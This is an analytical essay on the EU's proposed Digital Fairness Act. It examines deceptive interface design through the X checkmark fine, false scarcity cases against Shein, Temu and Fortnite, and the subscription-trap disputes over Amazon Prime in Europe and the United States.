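The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. Pingen's (2026) *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that the Commission found that the paid checkmark deceives users and exposes them to scams, including impersonation fraud. The other two breaches concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not deceptive design. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the checkmark.

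The finding against X concerned only its sale of a symbol that people had learned to read as proof of identity. The DSA does not oblige platforms to verify their users, according to UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice by the Polish communications regulator. X could have sold a badge in another shape, or one labelled "subscriber".

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark. On 16 February 2026 Musk, X and its parent company xAI Holdings each challenged the decision before the EU's General Court (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). The parent company wants the court to annul the decision or, failing that, to cancel or reduce its fine (EUR-Lex, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*, 2026). In July the Commission approved X's action plan for complying with the DSA (MediaPost, *EU Approves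 X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). The litigation continued, and in September, after the United States had backed Musk's challenge, the EU said it was ready to defend the fine (ABC News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

Article 10 would add little against X, because the Commission was able to act without it. It would matter more for companies that are not platforms. A tutoring company that sells lessons by its own staff might put a blue checkmark next to each tutor's name without checking any diplomas. Under Article 10(1), an authority could use much the same reasoning the Commission used against X. Today it would have to use the UCPD and show that parents were likely to book lessons because of the checkmark. That would not be difficult in this case, but it would be for a free service where the user buys nothing.

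The DFA could also make the position of platforms less clear. Academic critics of the X decision complain that it does not discuss whether the UCPD already covered the checkmark, in which case Article 25 of the DSA would not apply. The DFA would keep this exception. According to the European Commission, references to the UCPD in other laws would become references to the DFA, so Article 25 would not apply to practices the DFA covers. But Busch and colleagues' collection reports that the DFA would give way to the DSA where the two overlap. Read literally, each law would defer to the other on a deceptive checkmark.

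A court is unlikely to accept that neither Article 10 nor Article 25 applies. It would more likely follow the usual EU approach, under which a special law displaces a general one only if a company cannot comply with both, and a platform can easily comply with both articles. Still, a platform facing a large fine has good reason to make the argument, and lawyers could spend a year or two on it. Repealing the exception in Article 25 would be the simplest solution.

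If the General Court explains in its ruling what it means for an interface to deceive people, national courts will probably use that explanation when they apply the same word in Article 10(1) of the DFA, whatever happens to the fine.

### Who may lengthen the list

At present only the EU legislature can add to the UCPD's blacklist, and it is slow compared with an app, which can change its checkout page overnight. In 2017, for example, the Commission published guidance on brands that sold food in identical packaging but with different ingredients in different countries. In 2019 the legislature made this one of the practices that can count as misleading, but did not blacklist it. Member states had until November 2021 to write the new rule into national law.

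With a delegated act, the Commission drafts the new entry and adopts it after consulting national experts. Either Parliament or the Council can then reject it within a fixed period, usually two or three months. They can also revoke the Commission's power to add entries. If neither objects, the entry becomes law, and breaching it has the same consequences as breaching an original entry.

Sibony and colleagues, who had called for such a mechanism before the proposal appeared, welcome it but consider it too narrow. The DFA would let the Commission update only the digital entries, through Article 10 and a similar power in Article 17. They want to move the power to Article 5 so that it covers the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also happen offline, sometimes in the same form. For example, sellers might find a new way to wear down people who try to refuse an offer, and use it both in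 chat windows and on the phone. The Commission could blacklist the chat version within months, but blacklisting the phone version would require a new law.

Others doubt whether the Commission should have even the narrower power. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to delegate only changes to "non-essential elements" of a law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether a new outright ban is an essential element. The Court of Justice gave some guidance on this in *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, when it held that the legislature must itself make the political choices that involve weighing conflicting interests, especially where the rules seriously affect fundamental rights. A blacklist entry restricts a trader's freedom to run its business and prevents it from showing that its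 own use of a design harms nobody.

Article 10(1) offers an answer to this. If the legislature has already made the political choice to ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people, blacklisting a new type of fake notification only spells out what that ban means. But the argument works only for designs that would nearly always breach Article 10(1). If the Commission blacklisted every countdown clock, including accurate ones, it would be banning something the legislature had left lawful.

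Such a conflict is most likely over addictive design. In May 2026, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, wanted the DFA to blacklist unacceptable addictive practices as well as deceptive and manipulative ones. The Commission's proposal instead relies heavily on letting users switch addictive features off. A later delegated act that banned endless feeds outright would replace that compromise, and courts could well decide that only Parliament and the Council may make that change.

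The DFA could limit the risk by following the Digital Markets Act. That act allows the Commission to update the obligations of the largest platforms by delegated act, but only in listed ways, such as extending an existing duty to another type of service. The DFA could similarly require the Commission to show, with evidence, that a design regularly breaches the general ban before adding it to the list. Extending the power to the whole blacklist, as Sibony and colleagues want, would be harder to reconcile with Article 290, because offline practices are covered only by the broader tests in the older clauses and not by an equivalent of Article 10(1).

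### Whether existing law was enough

Business lawyers objected to new rules on dark patterns before the Commission had proposed any. In February 2026, the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody argued in *Digital Fairness Act* that the DSA, the GDPR and the UCPD together "may be sufficient", and that regulators were already using them. It cited an inquiry by the Commission and the Irish media regulator into whether some platforms' forms for reporting illegal content were so confusing that they breached Article 25. Freshfields' *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act* adds that enforcement of the DSA and other recent laws has barely started, so nobody can yet assess what they achieve.

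CCIA Europe (2025), an association of technology companies, asked the Commission to clarify existing rules instead of duplicating them, and asked for a law based on principles that could adapt to different services. These requests are hard to meet together. Article 10(1) is an adaptable principle, but it is also the part of Article 10 that most resembles existing law. The blacklist provides more clarity but is less adaptable.

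The European Commission replies that its Fitness Check found gaps and legal uncertainties which "significantly affect consumers and businesses alike", and that the UCPD predates personalised offers, digital subscriptions and in-app purchases. Yet in the same memorandum it credits the old principles with having delivered the "regulatory certainty" that a diverse market needs. Both statements can be true if the principles work well in general and badly for particular screen designs, but that supports a precise list more than another general ban.

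Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at the University of Osnabrück, agrees with the Commission that existing law has gaps. In his statement for Busch and colleagues' collection, he writes that the DFA covers exactly the topics that the DSA and the EU's AI Act leave out, such as influencer marketing, virtual currencies in games and AI shopping agents. He also welcomes the rules on dark patterns but doesn't list them among the gaps.

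On the text alone, the critics are largely right about Article 10(1), since the UCPD can already reach most manipulative designs by any trader. The DFA would also remove a little duplication, because Article 10 would absorb the separate rule on manipulative design in financial services sold at a distance. The critics have more trouble explaining why dark patterns are still so common. In a 2022 study for the Commission, researchers found at least one on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Critics can blame weak enforcement, but enforcement is weak partly because cases are hard to prove, and Article 10 would affect that difficulty even where it bans nothing new.

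## False scarcity in online shops: Shein and Fortnite

Consumer authorities have already acted against false scarcity under the 2005 rules, so their cases are a useful test of what a longer blacklist would change. Since May 2025 the Commission and four national authorities have pursued Shein, a fast-fashion retailer, over false deadlines among other things. A year earlier the Dutch authority fined Epic Games, the developer of the video game Fortnite, over its in-game shop, where many customers are children.

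### How urgency messages work

A countdown timer sets a deadline, which gives shoppers less time to compare prices, read reviews or decide whether they need the item. A low-stock message such as "Only 3 left" also hurries people, because someone else might buy the last one. It also suggests that the product is good, since others have apparently bought the rest. A message such as "27 people are looking at this" works mainly by suggesting that the product is good, although shoppers may also see the 27 people as rivals.

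Each of these messages makes a factual claim. A timer implies that when it reaches zero, the price will go up, the product will disappear or the parcel will leave a day later, so the timer is false if nothing changes.

A message is harder to judge when it is accurate but shoppers take it to mean something else. "27 people are looking at this" may mean that 27 people have opened the page in the past 24 hours, in any country and for any size. Or a shop might start a ten-minute timer for each new visitor and end the discount when it reaches zero, but offer the discount again to anyone who reopens the page in a private browser window.

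A true message can also pressure customers. Ticket websites often hold seats for a few minutes and show a clock until the customer pays. The clock is stressful, but the seats do go back on sale when it runs out, and without a limit abandoned baskets would block them for other buyers. Red digits or the same warning on every page add pressure without making a message less accurate. Under the UCPD, an authority would have to show that such features are aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, which is much harder than proving a statement false.

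### Effects on purchases

Researchers have mostly tested urgency messages by showing people an offer and asking how likely they would be to buy. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies and found that scarcity raised intention to buy on average, though the effect varied with the type of scarcity and the product. Intentions are a weak guide to purchases because survey respondents don't have to spend any money.

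*Learning from Inventory Availability Information* (Cui, Zhang and Bassamboo, 2019) studied real customers on Amazon. The site's short "lightning deals" show what share of the stock customers have already claimed, and the researchers raised this share in randomly chosen deals. A 10% increase in past claims led to about 2% more additions to shopping baskets in the next hour. The effect is modest, and not everyone who adds an item to a basket buys it, but it came from changing a single figure on the page.

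Other experiments found no effect. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered American adults a costly data protection plan and varied the design of the offer. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing all made people more likely to accept, but messages urging them to act at once did not. Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) also found that limited-time promotions in online shops often failed to increase interest in buying. Shoppers may have seen so many that they no longer believe them. The result for the data protection plan may not apply to goods with limited stock, such as a coat in a particular size, because the plan cannot sell out.

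A shop could cite these null results under the test for misleading practices, but not against a blacklist entry. That seems fair when the message is false, because a ban on false claims doesn't restrict honest shops. The evidence matters more when the message is accurate, because a ban would also remove information that people want. For example, someone who needs a coat by Friday would want to know that only two are left.

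### How common false timers are

In a sweep, national authorities coordinated by the European Commission check many websites for the same few practices and then follow up on the suspicious ones. In January 2023, the Commission published the results of a sweep in which authorities from 23 member states, Norway and Iceland looked for fake countdown timers, interfaces that steer people towards a choice, and hidden information. They found at least one of these on 148 of 399 online shops (37%), according to the Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023). The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports that 42 of the shops, about 11%, had fake timers.

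All these shops sold products on their own account, according to the European Commission's overview of past sweeps, so the figures exclude other companies' sales through marketplaces. Sweeps are also targeted checks, not random samples, so 11% is not an estimate for all European online shops.

Authorities checked another 314 traders during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Of these, 18% used pressure-selling techniques such as timers or claims that a product was running out, and more than half of those cases were misleading, according to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026). That is about 57 traders, at least 29 of whom misled customers. The 2005 ban on false deadlines does not cover the remaining traders, up to 28, whose messages the authorities did not find misleading. The two sweeps do not show a trend, because the later one also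 covered stock claims and took place when shops advertise most aggressively.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports an automated search of far more shops, about 11,000 websites. The search found countdown timers on 361 of them, and the timers on 140 of those were deceptive. It also found low-stock messages on 581 websites, but the researchers could show that the messages were false on only 17. That number is probably low because a browser doesn't show a shop's actual stock, whereas anyone can check a timer by waiting for it to run out, and not because shops are more honest about stock.

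### How to prove that a timer or stock count is false

Screenshots from before and after the deadline are the basic evidence that a timer is false, as with the €60 coat. The investigator should take the second one in a fresh browser, because a website may recognise a returning visitor and show them something different. One expired timer may not be enough. If the sale continues the next day, the shop can plausibly say that it extended the sale because it went well. That is hard to believe after eight "final" days in a row, so the investigator should record several rounds.

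The code that a website sends to the browser is sometimes enough to show whether a scarcity claim is false. Mathur and colleagues found timers that restarted whenever someone reloaded the page, and stock figures that came from a random number generator. If a script picks a number between 3 and 9 and displays it as the remaining stock, the authority can show that the figure is made up without checking warehouse records.

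Large shops usually calculate stock and visitor figures on their own servers, so outsiders see only the result. To check these figures, national consumer authorities must use their legal powers. EU law already allows them to demand documents and data from traders, and to make test purchases under a false name if necessary. For a stock message, the authority should ask for the stock records at the exact time of the screenshot and the rule that triggers the message. For "27 people are looking at this", it needs the visitor logs and the period over which the shop counts visitors.

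The rule matters most when the message contains no number. Suppose a shop shows "Almost sold out" whenever less than 20% of the original stock remains. If the shop started with 5,000 shirts, the message appears when 999 are left. The software is working as intended and the records are accurate, so the authority has to argue about what "almost" means to a shopper. On a marketplace, an independent seller may supply the stock figure while the platform writes the message, so the authority would also need records from both to show who was responsible.

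### The old ban and the new entries

Point 7 of the 2005 blacklist, which bans false time limits, already covers most fake timers. The new list would go further, judging by *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business*, a guide by the website-management software company MainWP. The guide paraphrases all ten entries, one of which would ban false claims about low stock or a product's popularity, apparently including invented crowds of shoppers.

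Another entry would ban traders from persistently displaying statements about availability or popularity throughout the ordering process to create an impression of scarcity. MainWP's paraphrase does not require the statements to be false. If the annex has the same wording, a shop with three coats left could break the law by repeating "Only 3 left" on the product page, in the basket and at payment. This would be a much larger change than the ban on false claims, because it would cover forms of pressure that point 7 does not.

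It would also partly answer a question that the law firm Freshfields raised a year before the proposal about how legislators would distinguish a legitimate short promotion from undue urgency. A shop could announce once that its sale ends on Sunday, if that is true, but could not repeat the warning on the payment page. This answer works less well for the ticket website, because its clock stays on the screen throughout the order and arguably creates an impression of scarcity, yet customers need to know when they will lose their seats.

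Shops could also argue that the entry doesn't cover accurate messages, because if only three coats remain, the scarcity is real and not just an "impression". Parliament and the Council could prevent that argument by adding "whether or not the statement is accurate", with an exception for real reservations.

### The case against Shein

In May 2025 the Commission and the consumer authorities of Belgium, France, Ireland and the Netherlands called on Shein to change practices that may have broken EU consumer law. The Irish authority, CCPC (2025), listed fake discounts, pressure selling and unclear information about consumer rights, and gave the company one month to propose commitments. The alleged pressure selling included false purchase deadlines, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission notifies SHEIN of consumer protection concerns*. The authorities relied on four EU directives,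 including the UCPD. They asked Shein for further information and kept the investigation open, according to the Commission's announcement, republished by ICPEN, an international network of consumer authorities.

National authorities have fined Shein several times since then, but for other practices. In July 2025 France fined it €40 million for misleading discounts and environmental claims. French officials had compared advertised discounts with earlier prices and found no reduction in 57% of the offers they checked, a smaller reduction than advertised in 19%, and a price increase in 11%. In June 2026 France added fines of €16.7 million and €5.7 million, according to InternetUA's *Франція оштрафувала платформу Shein за порушення прав споживачів* (2026). The larger fine concerned order confirmations that left out the price, the seller's name or the delivery time, and the smaller one concerned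 withdrawal rights and missing environmental information. Shein called the fines disproportionate, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected consumers, and said it would contest both fines.

China Economic Review's *Fast fashion gets fined* (2026) also reports that France fined Shein about $174 million in September 2025 for privacy violations, and that Italy fined it about $1.2 million for misleading environmental claims. In the United States, Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle allegations that it misled customers about its products and policies (CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims*).

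The coordinated European case still appears to be open, a year and a half after the one-month deadline. The authorities do not seem to have announced any commitments from Shein or a fine for false deadlines. Shein also faces a separate Commission investigation under the DSA, opened in February 2026. *Shein afronta multas potenciales de hasta 3.800 millones solo por sus litigios* (García Ropero, 2026) estimates the company's potential fines in Europe at up to €3.8 billion and links the largest to an investigation into illegal products, not to its sales tactics.

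A parallel case against Temu, another online marketplace with Chinese roots, has gone further. The authorities notified Temu of its infringements in November 2024 and accepted its commitments on 26 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), Temu promised to end messages such as "almost sold out" on its main page and product listings. The summary does not limit this promise to false messages, so Temu may have given up accurate ones too. But it does not mention the basket or the payment page, where the new entry on persistent messages would also apply. Temu also promised that its future designs would respect the commitments, which should make it harder to bring back the same message in another form.

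Existing law was therefore enough to stop the practice that the Commission gave as an example when it proposed the DFA, although doing so took two years.

For Shein, the new list would change little about false deadlines, because point 7 already bans them. It would help the authorities more if the company also invented stock figures, and most if its messages turned out to be accurate but persistent. None of the ten entries in MainWP's paraphrase covers fake discounts, which led to France's €40 million fine. A longer list by itself would not have made Shein answer sooner either. The authorities had a blacklist entry for false deadlines from the start, but getting a large company to change its website in many countries at once has been slow.

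### The case against Fortnite

Fortnite is free to play, and Epic Games earns money from it partly by selling outfits and other extras in an in-game "Item Shop". The shop showed 24-hour countdown timers, according to CMS's *ACM fines Epic Games after ruling Fortnite encouraged children to buy*. The Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) investigated the shop and found that it pressured children to buy in several ways, including through misleading timers and advertisements that directly urged them to make purchases.

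In May 2024 ACM fined Epic €1,125,000. Half of this (€562,500) was for timers on items that stayed on sale longer than the timers suggested, according to Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From Epic's Dutch Fine For Unfair Marketing To Kids*. The other half was for phrases such as "Get it now" and "Buy now", according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite shop updated as Epic gets fined over microtransactions once again*. ACM also found that the overall design of the shop exploited children's vulnerabilities and fell short of professional diligence. Since the first two violations account for the whole fine, ACM seems to have addressed this third finding through a binding instruction to change the shop.

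It was probably easy to prove that the timers were false. An investigator could note which outfits had a timer on Monday and check whether they were still on sale on Tuesday. Epic's sales schedule would also show whether the company already planned to keep them on sale. A child who sees an outfit next to a clock will naturally think the outfit is about to disappear, even if, as Epic might have replied, the clock accurately showed when the shop would next refresh its selection, which happened every 24 hours.

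After the decision, Epic replaced the shop's countdown with a display in the player's local time and added the date each item would leave the shop, as GAMINGbible (2024) reported. From 24 May 2024, players under 18 in the Netherlands could no longer buy items on sale for less than 48 hours.

Epic also went to court, but it did not contest the finding on misleading timers or the amount of the fines. On 14 January 2026 the District Court of Rotterdam ruled for ACM on every point Epic did contest, according to ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam*. The judges agreed that Epic had directly urged children to buy, that the shop's design fell short of professional diligence, and that ACM was right to judge the practices from the perspective of children under 18. Either side could still appeal to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases. Because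 Epic did not contest the timer finding, the ruling supports the fine but sets no precedent on when a timer is false.

The new list would have added little to either half of the fine. Point 7 of the existing blacklist already bans false time limits. A company could dispute whether 24 hours is "very limited", and the new entry on availability might remove that argument. Point 28 already bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy, but Epic still fought over "Buy now" for more than a year and a half. A blacklist entry therefore does not guarantee a quick case when a company disputes what the entry covers.

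The DFA could make more difference to the third finding. ACM had to show a lack of professional diligence to object to the design of the whole shop, which the general ban in Article 10(1) would not require. The entry on persistent scarcity messages might also help if children kept seeing the timers during the purchase. But no entry in MainWP's paraphrase sets a minimum time for an offer, so the 48-hour rule for Dutch players goes further than the list. Fortnite could still sell children in other countries an outfit that is available for only a day, with an accurate timer beside it.

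A rule outside the blacklist would probably protect these children better. Fortnite sells its outfits for V-Bucks, a virtual currency that players buy with real money. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 14 of the DFA would require traders to disable such currencies by default for minors in products aimed at children or that the trader knows children use. A 12-year-old could still see the clock but could not spend V-Bucks without a parent's approval.

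## Free trials and difficult cancellation: Amazon Prime

Subscription traps profit from customers who forget to cancel or give up trying, unlike the timers in the Shein and Fortnite cases, which hurried people into buying. A free trial may turn into a paid contract unless the customer stops it, and a company may make cancelling take much longer than signing up. Authorities in Europe and the United States have challenged Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery, video and other services. The European authorities got Amazon to offer two-click cancellation without fining it, and the American case ended in a $2.5 billion settlement.

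### How the two designs work

In a typical free trial, the company takes the customer's card details on the first day and charges the card when the free period ends. American regulators call this a "negative option", because the seller treats silence as acceptance. In *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*, Nordqvist (2026) contrasts it with a trial that blocks the paid features at the end until the customer has seen the price and chosen to continue. A customer who forgets about that kind of trial loses access instead of being charged.

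According to Freshfields, 90% of consumers in the Commission's Fitness Check said that companies had asked them for payment information when they signed up for a free trial, and 29% said their trials often became paid subscriptions without their being aware of it. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have overlooked a clear notice. ECC-Net, a network of advice centres for cross-border shoppers, still receives many complaints about subscription traps, which often begin with a free trial or a cheap introductory offer.

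EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online contract without giving a reason, but this often doesn't help with free trials. According to Inside Privacy, the period starts when the subscription contract does, even if it begins with a free trial. If a customer starts a 30-day trial on 1 March, the right to withdraw expires on 15 March, before the first charge on 31 March. The Court of Justice held in *Sofatutor* (2023) that the customer gets a second chance to withdraw when the trial becomes a paid subscription only if the trader failed to say clearly at the outset that it would.

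A long cancellation process affects people who remember their subscription and want to end it. Inside Privacy reports that 69% of the consumers consulted for the Fitness Check had some technical difficulty cancelling an online contract. These difficulties include websites designed to slow people down, but the figure does not show how many companies made cancelling difficult on purpose.

### Joining and leaving Prime

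According to the FTC's complaint against Amazon, shoppers about to pay for something else saw a page with a large button offering free two-day delivery. Clicking it started a Prime trial. To refuse, they had to find a smaller link with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". The price and the automatic renewal appeared in less prominent text. A hurried shopper could easily think the button selected a delivery method.

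Joining took one or two clicks. Until April 2023, leaving on the American website took at least six, across four pages with 15 options. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. It went as follows:

1. On the membership page, the customer opened a menu and clicked "End Membership", which did not end the membership but led to another page.
2. The next page invited the customer to look back at their "journey with Prime" and advertised its services. The customer could ask for a reminder later, keep the benefits or continue to cancel.
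3. Another page offered different payment plans, such as paying by the year, with similar buttons for staying or continuing.
4. The last page had five options, including pausing the membership and ending it on a later date. Only "End Now" ended it immediately.

Anyone who closed the browser before the last step remained a member. Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that Prime cancellations had at one point fallen by 14% after Amazon introduced this cancellation process. Some members may have decided to stay after reading about the benefits, and the figure doesn't distinguish them from those who gave up or thought they had already cancelled.

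### The 2022 commitment in Europe

*You Can Log Out, But You Can Never Leave*, a January 2021 report by the government-funded Norwegian Consumer Council, criticised Prime's complicated menus, slanted wording and repeated nudges to stay. After the council, BEUC and other organisations complained, the Commission and national authorities began talks with Amazon. Amazon first relabelled its buttons and shortened some of the text.

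On 1 July 2022 the Commission announced that Amazon had agreed to let members in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein cancel in two clicks, using a prominent cancel button. The change covered computers, phones and tablets. The authorities imposed no fine. They relied on the UCPD's rule on onerous obstacles, which does not specify a number of clicks.

The authorities therefore used existing law to solve the cancellation problem in little more than a year, and Europeans got the shorter cancellation process about nine months before Americans. But the commitment bound only Amazon and covered only cancellation. It did not require Amazon to ask trial members whether they wanted to start paying.

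### The American lawsuit and settlement

The FTC sued Amazon in federal court in Seattle in June 2023, partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That law requires a company selling a negative option online to disclose all material terms before it takes billing information, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Amazon denied the allegations and said it made joining and leaving Prime clear and simple.

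On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms. A jury was to decide the remaining questions, including whether the cancellation process was simple. The trial began the following week, and the parties settled on 25 September.

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people whom Amazon had enrolled without their clear consent or who had struggled to cancel. That is an average of about $43 each. The settlement also requires Amazon to:

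- provide a clear and conspicuous button for declining Prime, and stop using wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping";
- disclose the price, the dates and frequency of charges, the automatic renewal and the way to cancel during sign-up;
- let people cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up.

The case settled before the jury decided whether a six-click cancellation process can be "simple". The FTC had adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule for all companies in October 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, shortly before its main provisions were due to take effect. Other American companies therefore cannot tell from the Amazon case how many screens a cancellation process may have.

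### Experiments on sign-ups to a paid service

Amazon has not published a test that randomly assigned customers to different versions of these pages. The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, who found no effect from urgency messages but large effects from other designs. In their first experiment, 1,963 American adults took a survey about privacy. The researchers then said they had signed the participants up for a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after six free months. Participants believed the offer was real and could accept or decline it.

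One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11.3% accepted. In a second group, which saw mild dark patterns, 25.8% accepted. The accept button was labelled as recommended, and the alternative was "Other options" rather than a refusal. People who clicked it had to state that they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason. In a third group, which saw more aggressive designs, 41.9% accepted. Anyone who still refused had to view screens about identity theft, with a forced wait on each, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

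For every 1,000 people, the mild version would produce about 145 extra subscribers and the aggressive version about 306. Only the aggressive version made participants noticeably angrier. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has reason to prefer mild dark patterns, because customers are less likely to complain about them. Less educated participants were more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Raising the monthly fee had little effect on how many people accepted.

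In a second experiment, with more than 3,700 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the designs separately. Hiding the cost in less prominent text raised acceptance from about 15% to 30%. Trick questions were about as effective, and obstacles to refusing also had a clear effect. Loaded wording had a moderate effect, as did telling people that others had accepted. Amazon's checkout page combined inconspicuous terms with loaded wording, so the results suggest that the small print increased sign-ups more than the sentence about not wanting free delivery.

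The experiments measured whether participants accepted the plan, not what they did six months later. Some would have cancelled before paying, and others might have found the plan useful. In *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (2025), Zac, Huang and colleagues again found that dark patterns worked on online consumers. But some worked less well when people had to take an extra step to pay, which matters here because participants in the earlier experiments did not have to enter their card details. Unlike Luguri and Strahilevitz, Zac, Huang and colleagues found only weak evidence that education, income or age made people more susceptible, which supports rules that protect everyone. Their finding about the extra payment step suggests that asking people to decide again at the end of a trial could undo some of the effect of a manipulative sign-up page.

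*Selling Subscriptions* (2025), by Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, uses payment data on ten popular services in the United States to estimate how much sellers earn from customers' inattention. When a bank replaces a customer's card, some subscriptions stop until the customer enters the new number, so the customer has to decide again whether to keep paying. Cancellations rose sharply when cards were replaced. The economists estimated that inattention increased revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. These customers had not necessarily met any obstacle to cancelling, so a short cancellation route alone would not remove much of this revenue.

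### The DFA's rules on subscriptions

The DFA has separate rules for the end of a trial, for each renewal and for cancellation. Nordqvist reports that under Article 20, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the trader reminded the customer and the customer actively accepted the change. A customer who ignored the reminder would owe nothing. At present, the subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing.

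The rule would add little to existing law if a trader could obtain the consumer's acceptance on the first day of the trial, through a box next to the card details. The German experts in Busch and colleagues' collection read the proposal as requiring confirmation at the end of the trial, which would prevent this.

Article 20 might not cover a company that charges €1 for the first month and €15 for each month after that, because the company could argue that this is a discount rather than a free trial. Consumers already complain to ECC-Net about cheap introductory offers like this. An authority might invoke Article 29, which bans undermining the digital rules, against a company that replaced its free trial with a €1 trial to avoid Article 20, but it would have more difficulty if the company had always charged €1. Parliament and the Council could close the gap by extending Article 20 to any introductory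 price well below the normal one.

The articles after Article 20 deal with renewal and cancellation. According to *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (Bergmann, 2026), traders would have to send a notice before every automatic renewal. The news service epd medien reports in *EU will digitalen Verbraucherschutz stärken* (2026) that the Commission wants to ban "unwanted" automatic renewals, which sounds stricter. The two accounts are compatible if a customer who doesn't respond to the notice counts as wanting the renewal. Renewal would then remain the default, unlike the conversion of a trial to a paid subscription.

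France already requires traders to inform customers before an automatic renewal, according to Osborne Clarke. How useful these notices are depends on the length of the contract. One email before an annual charge of €90 is hard to object to, but a monthly subscriber would get 12 a year and would probably stop reading them within a few months. A notice would be more informative if it also stated when the customer last used the service, especially if that was many months ago.

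Stanciuc writes that every online subscription would also need a termination button, and that customers would be able to cancel online in a few clicks. They would also keep the right to reach a human, which they may need if the button fails or they dispute a charge, but the rule should not let companies require customers to talk to staff before cancelling. Germany has required a cancellation button since 2022. Bergmann points out that German traders have also had to provide a withdrawal button since June 2026, for customers who change their minds within the 14-day withdrawal period.

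The blacklist would overlap with these rules. Its entry on repeated attempts to reverse a decision could apply to a customer who has asked to leave, and its entry on complicated refusals could apply to an offer at the checkout. MainWP also mentions cancellations that take far longer than signing up, alongside fake scarcity and pre-ticked extras, so such cancellations may be on the blacklist too. The separate rule on cancellation would cover them either way. Under Article 5(4)(c), an authority relying on that rule would not need to prove that a seven-page process had kept anyone from leaving.

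### The proposed rules applied to Amazon's screens

The table applies the DFA to the American screens described in the FTC's complaint, as if Amazon had used them in Europe. It covers each stage from sign-up to cancellation.

| Stage | Most relevant rule | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout page with a large button and a small refusal link | General ban in Article 10(1) | Amazon would have to make refusing as easy to see as accepting |
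| First charge after the free trial | Article 20 | Amazon would need a reminder and the member's active acceptance |
| Later monthly or annual charges | Rule on automatic renewal | Amazon would have to send a notice before each charge |
| "End Membership" button that led to more pages | Rule on cancellation | The button would have to start a short route out |
| Pages about benefits and other payment plans | Blacklist entry on repeated attempts | Amazon would probably have to remove at least one of them |
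| Final page with five options | Rule on cancellation | Amazon could ask when the membership should end, but not much else |

The checkout page is the least certain case. Refusing took a single click, so it was hardly "complicated", and the wording was true. An authority would have to rely on Article 10(1), and the experiments on hidden costs would support its case. The Consumer Rights Directive would also help, because it requires traders to state the price immediately before an order and to label the button so that the obligation to pay is clear. Article 20 would make the dispute less important in practice, because a shopper who had joined by mistake would get a clear question before the first payment.

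The two persuasion pages fit the blacklist better. The customer had already made a decision by clicking "End Membership", and Amazon then tried twice to change it. Amazon could reply that offering a cheaper plan gives the customer new information rather than repeating a request. That argument is plausible for the payment plans but weak for the page about the "journey with Prime", where Amazon described benefits members had already been paying for.

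Part of the final page is defensible. A company has to ask customers when they want their membership to end, because some may want to keep it for the period they have paid for, while others may prefer to leave immediately and claim any refund due. But it could ask this before the fourth page and without adding buttons for staying.

Amazon should already comply with the cancellation rule in Europe under its 2022 commitment. Article 20 would bring a larger change for its European customers.

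### Retention offers and automatic renewal

Businesses argue that retention offers, made to customers who are about to leave, can benefit both sides. In the United States, Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year, so a member who pays monthly could save about $41 a year by switching to the annual plan. Some people cancel without knowing that a cheaper plan exists. Others may not realise that leaving will delete stored photos or end a relative's access. However, a member who hardly uses Prime saves more by leaving than by switching, and the page promoted only switching.

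Automatic renewal is also convenient, since few people want their antivirus software or photo storage to lapse because they missed an email. The DFA would largely preserve this convenience by allowing automatic renewal after a notice. Trials are different because the customer has not yet decided to pay, and a lapse after 30 days usually does them little harm.

German press publishers are more critical. According to epd medien, their associations BDZV and MVFP called the proposal a "dangerous restriction" of their business models because it would impose new information duties and ban successful subscription designs. The publishers have reason to worry about revenue. Suppose 1,000 readers start a newspaper trial, of whom 500 want to continue, 150 cancel and 350 forget. With automatic conversion, 850 pay for the first month. Under Article 20, perhaps 450 would pay, because the 350 would not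 be charged and some of the 500 would overlook the reminder. Losing those 50 subscribers would hurt the newspaper and inconvenience the readers, but the other 350 of the 400 lost payments would have come from people who had not decided to subscribe.

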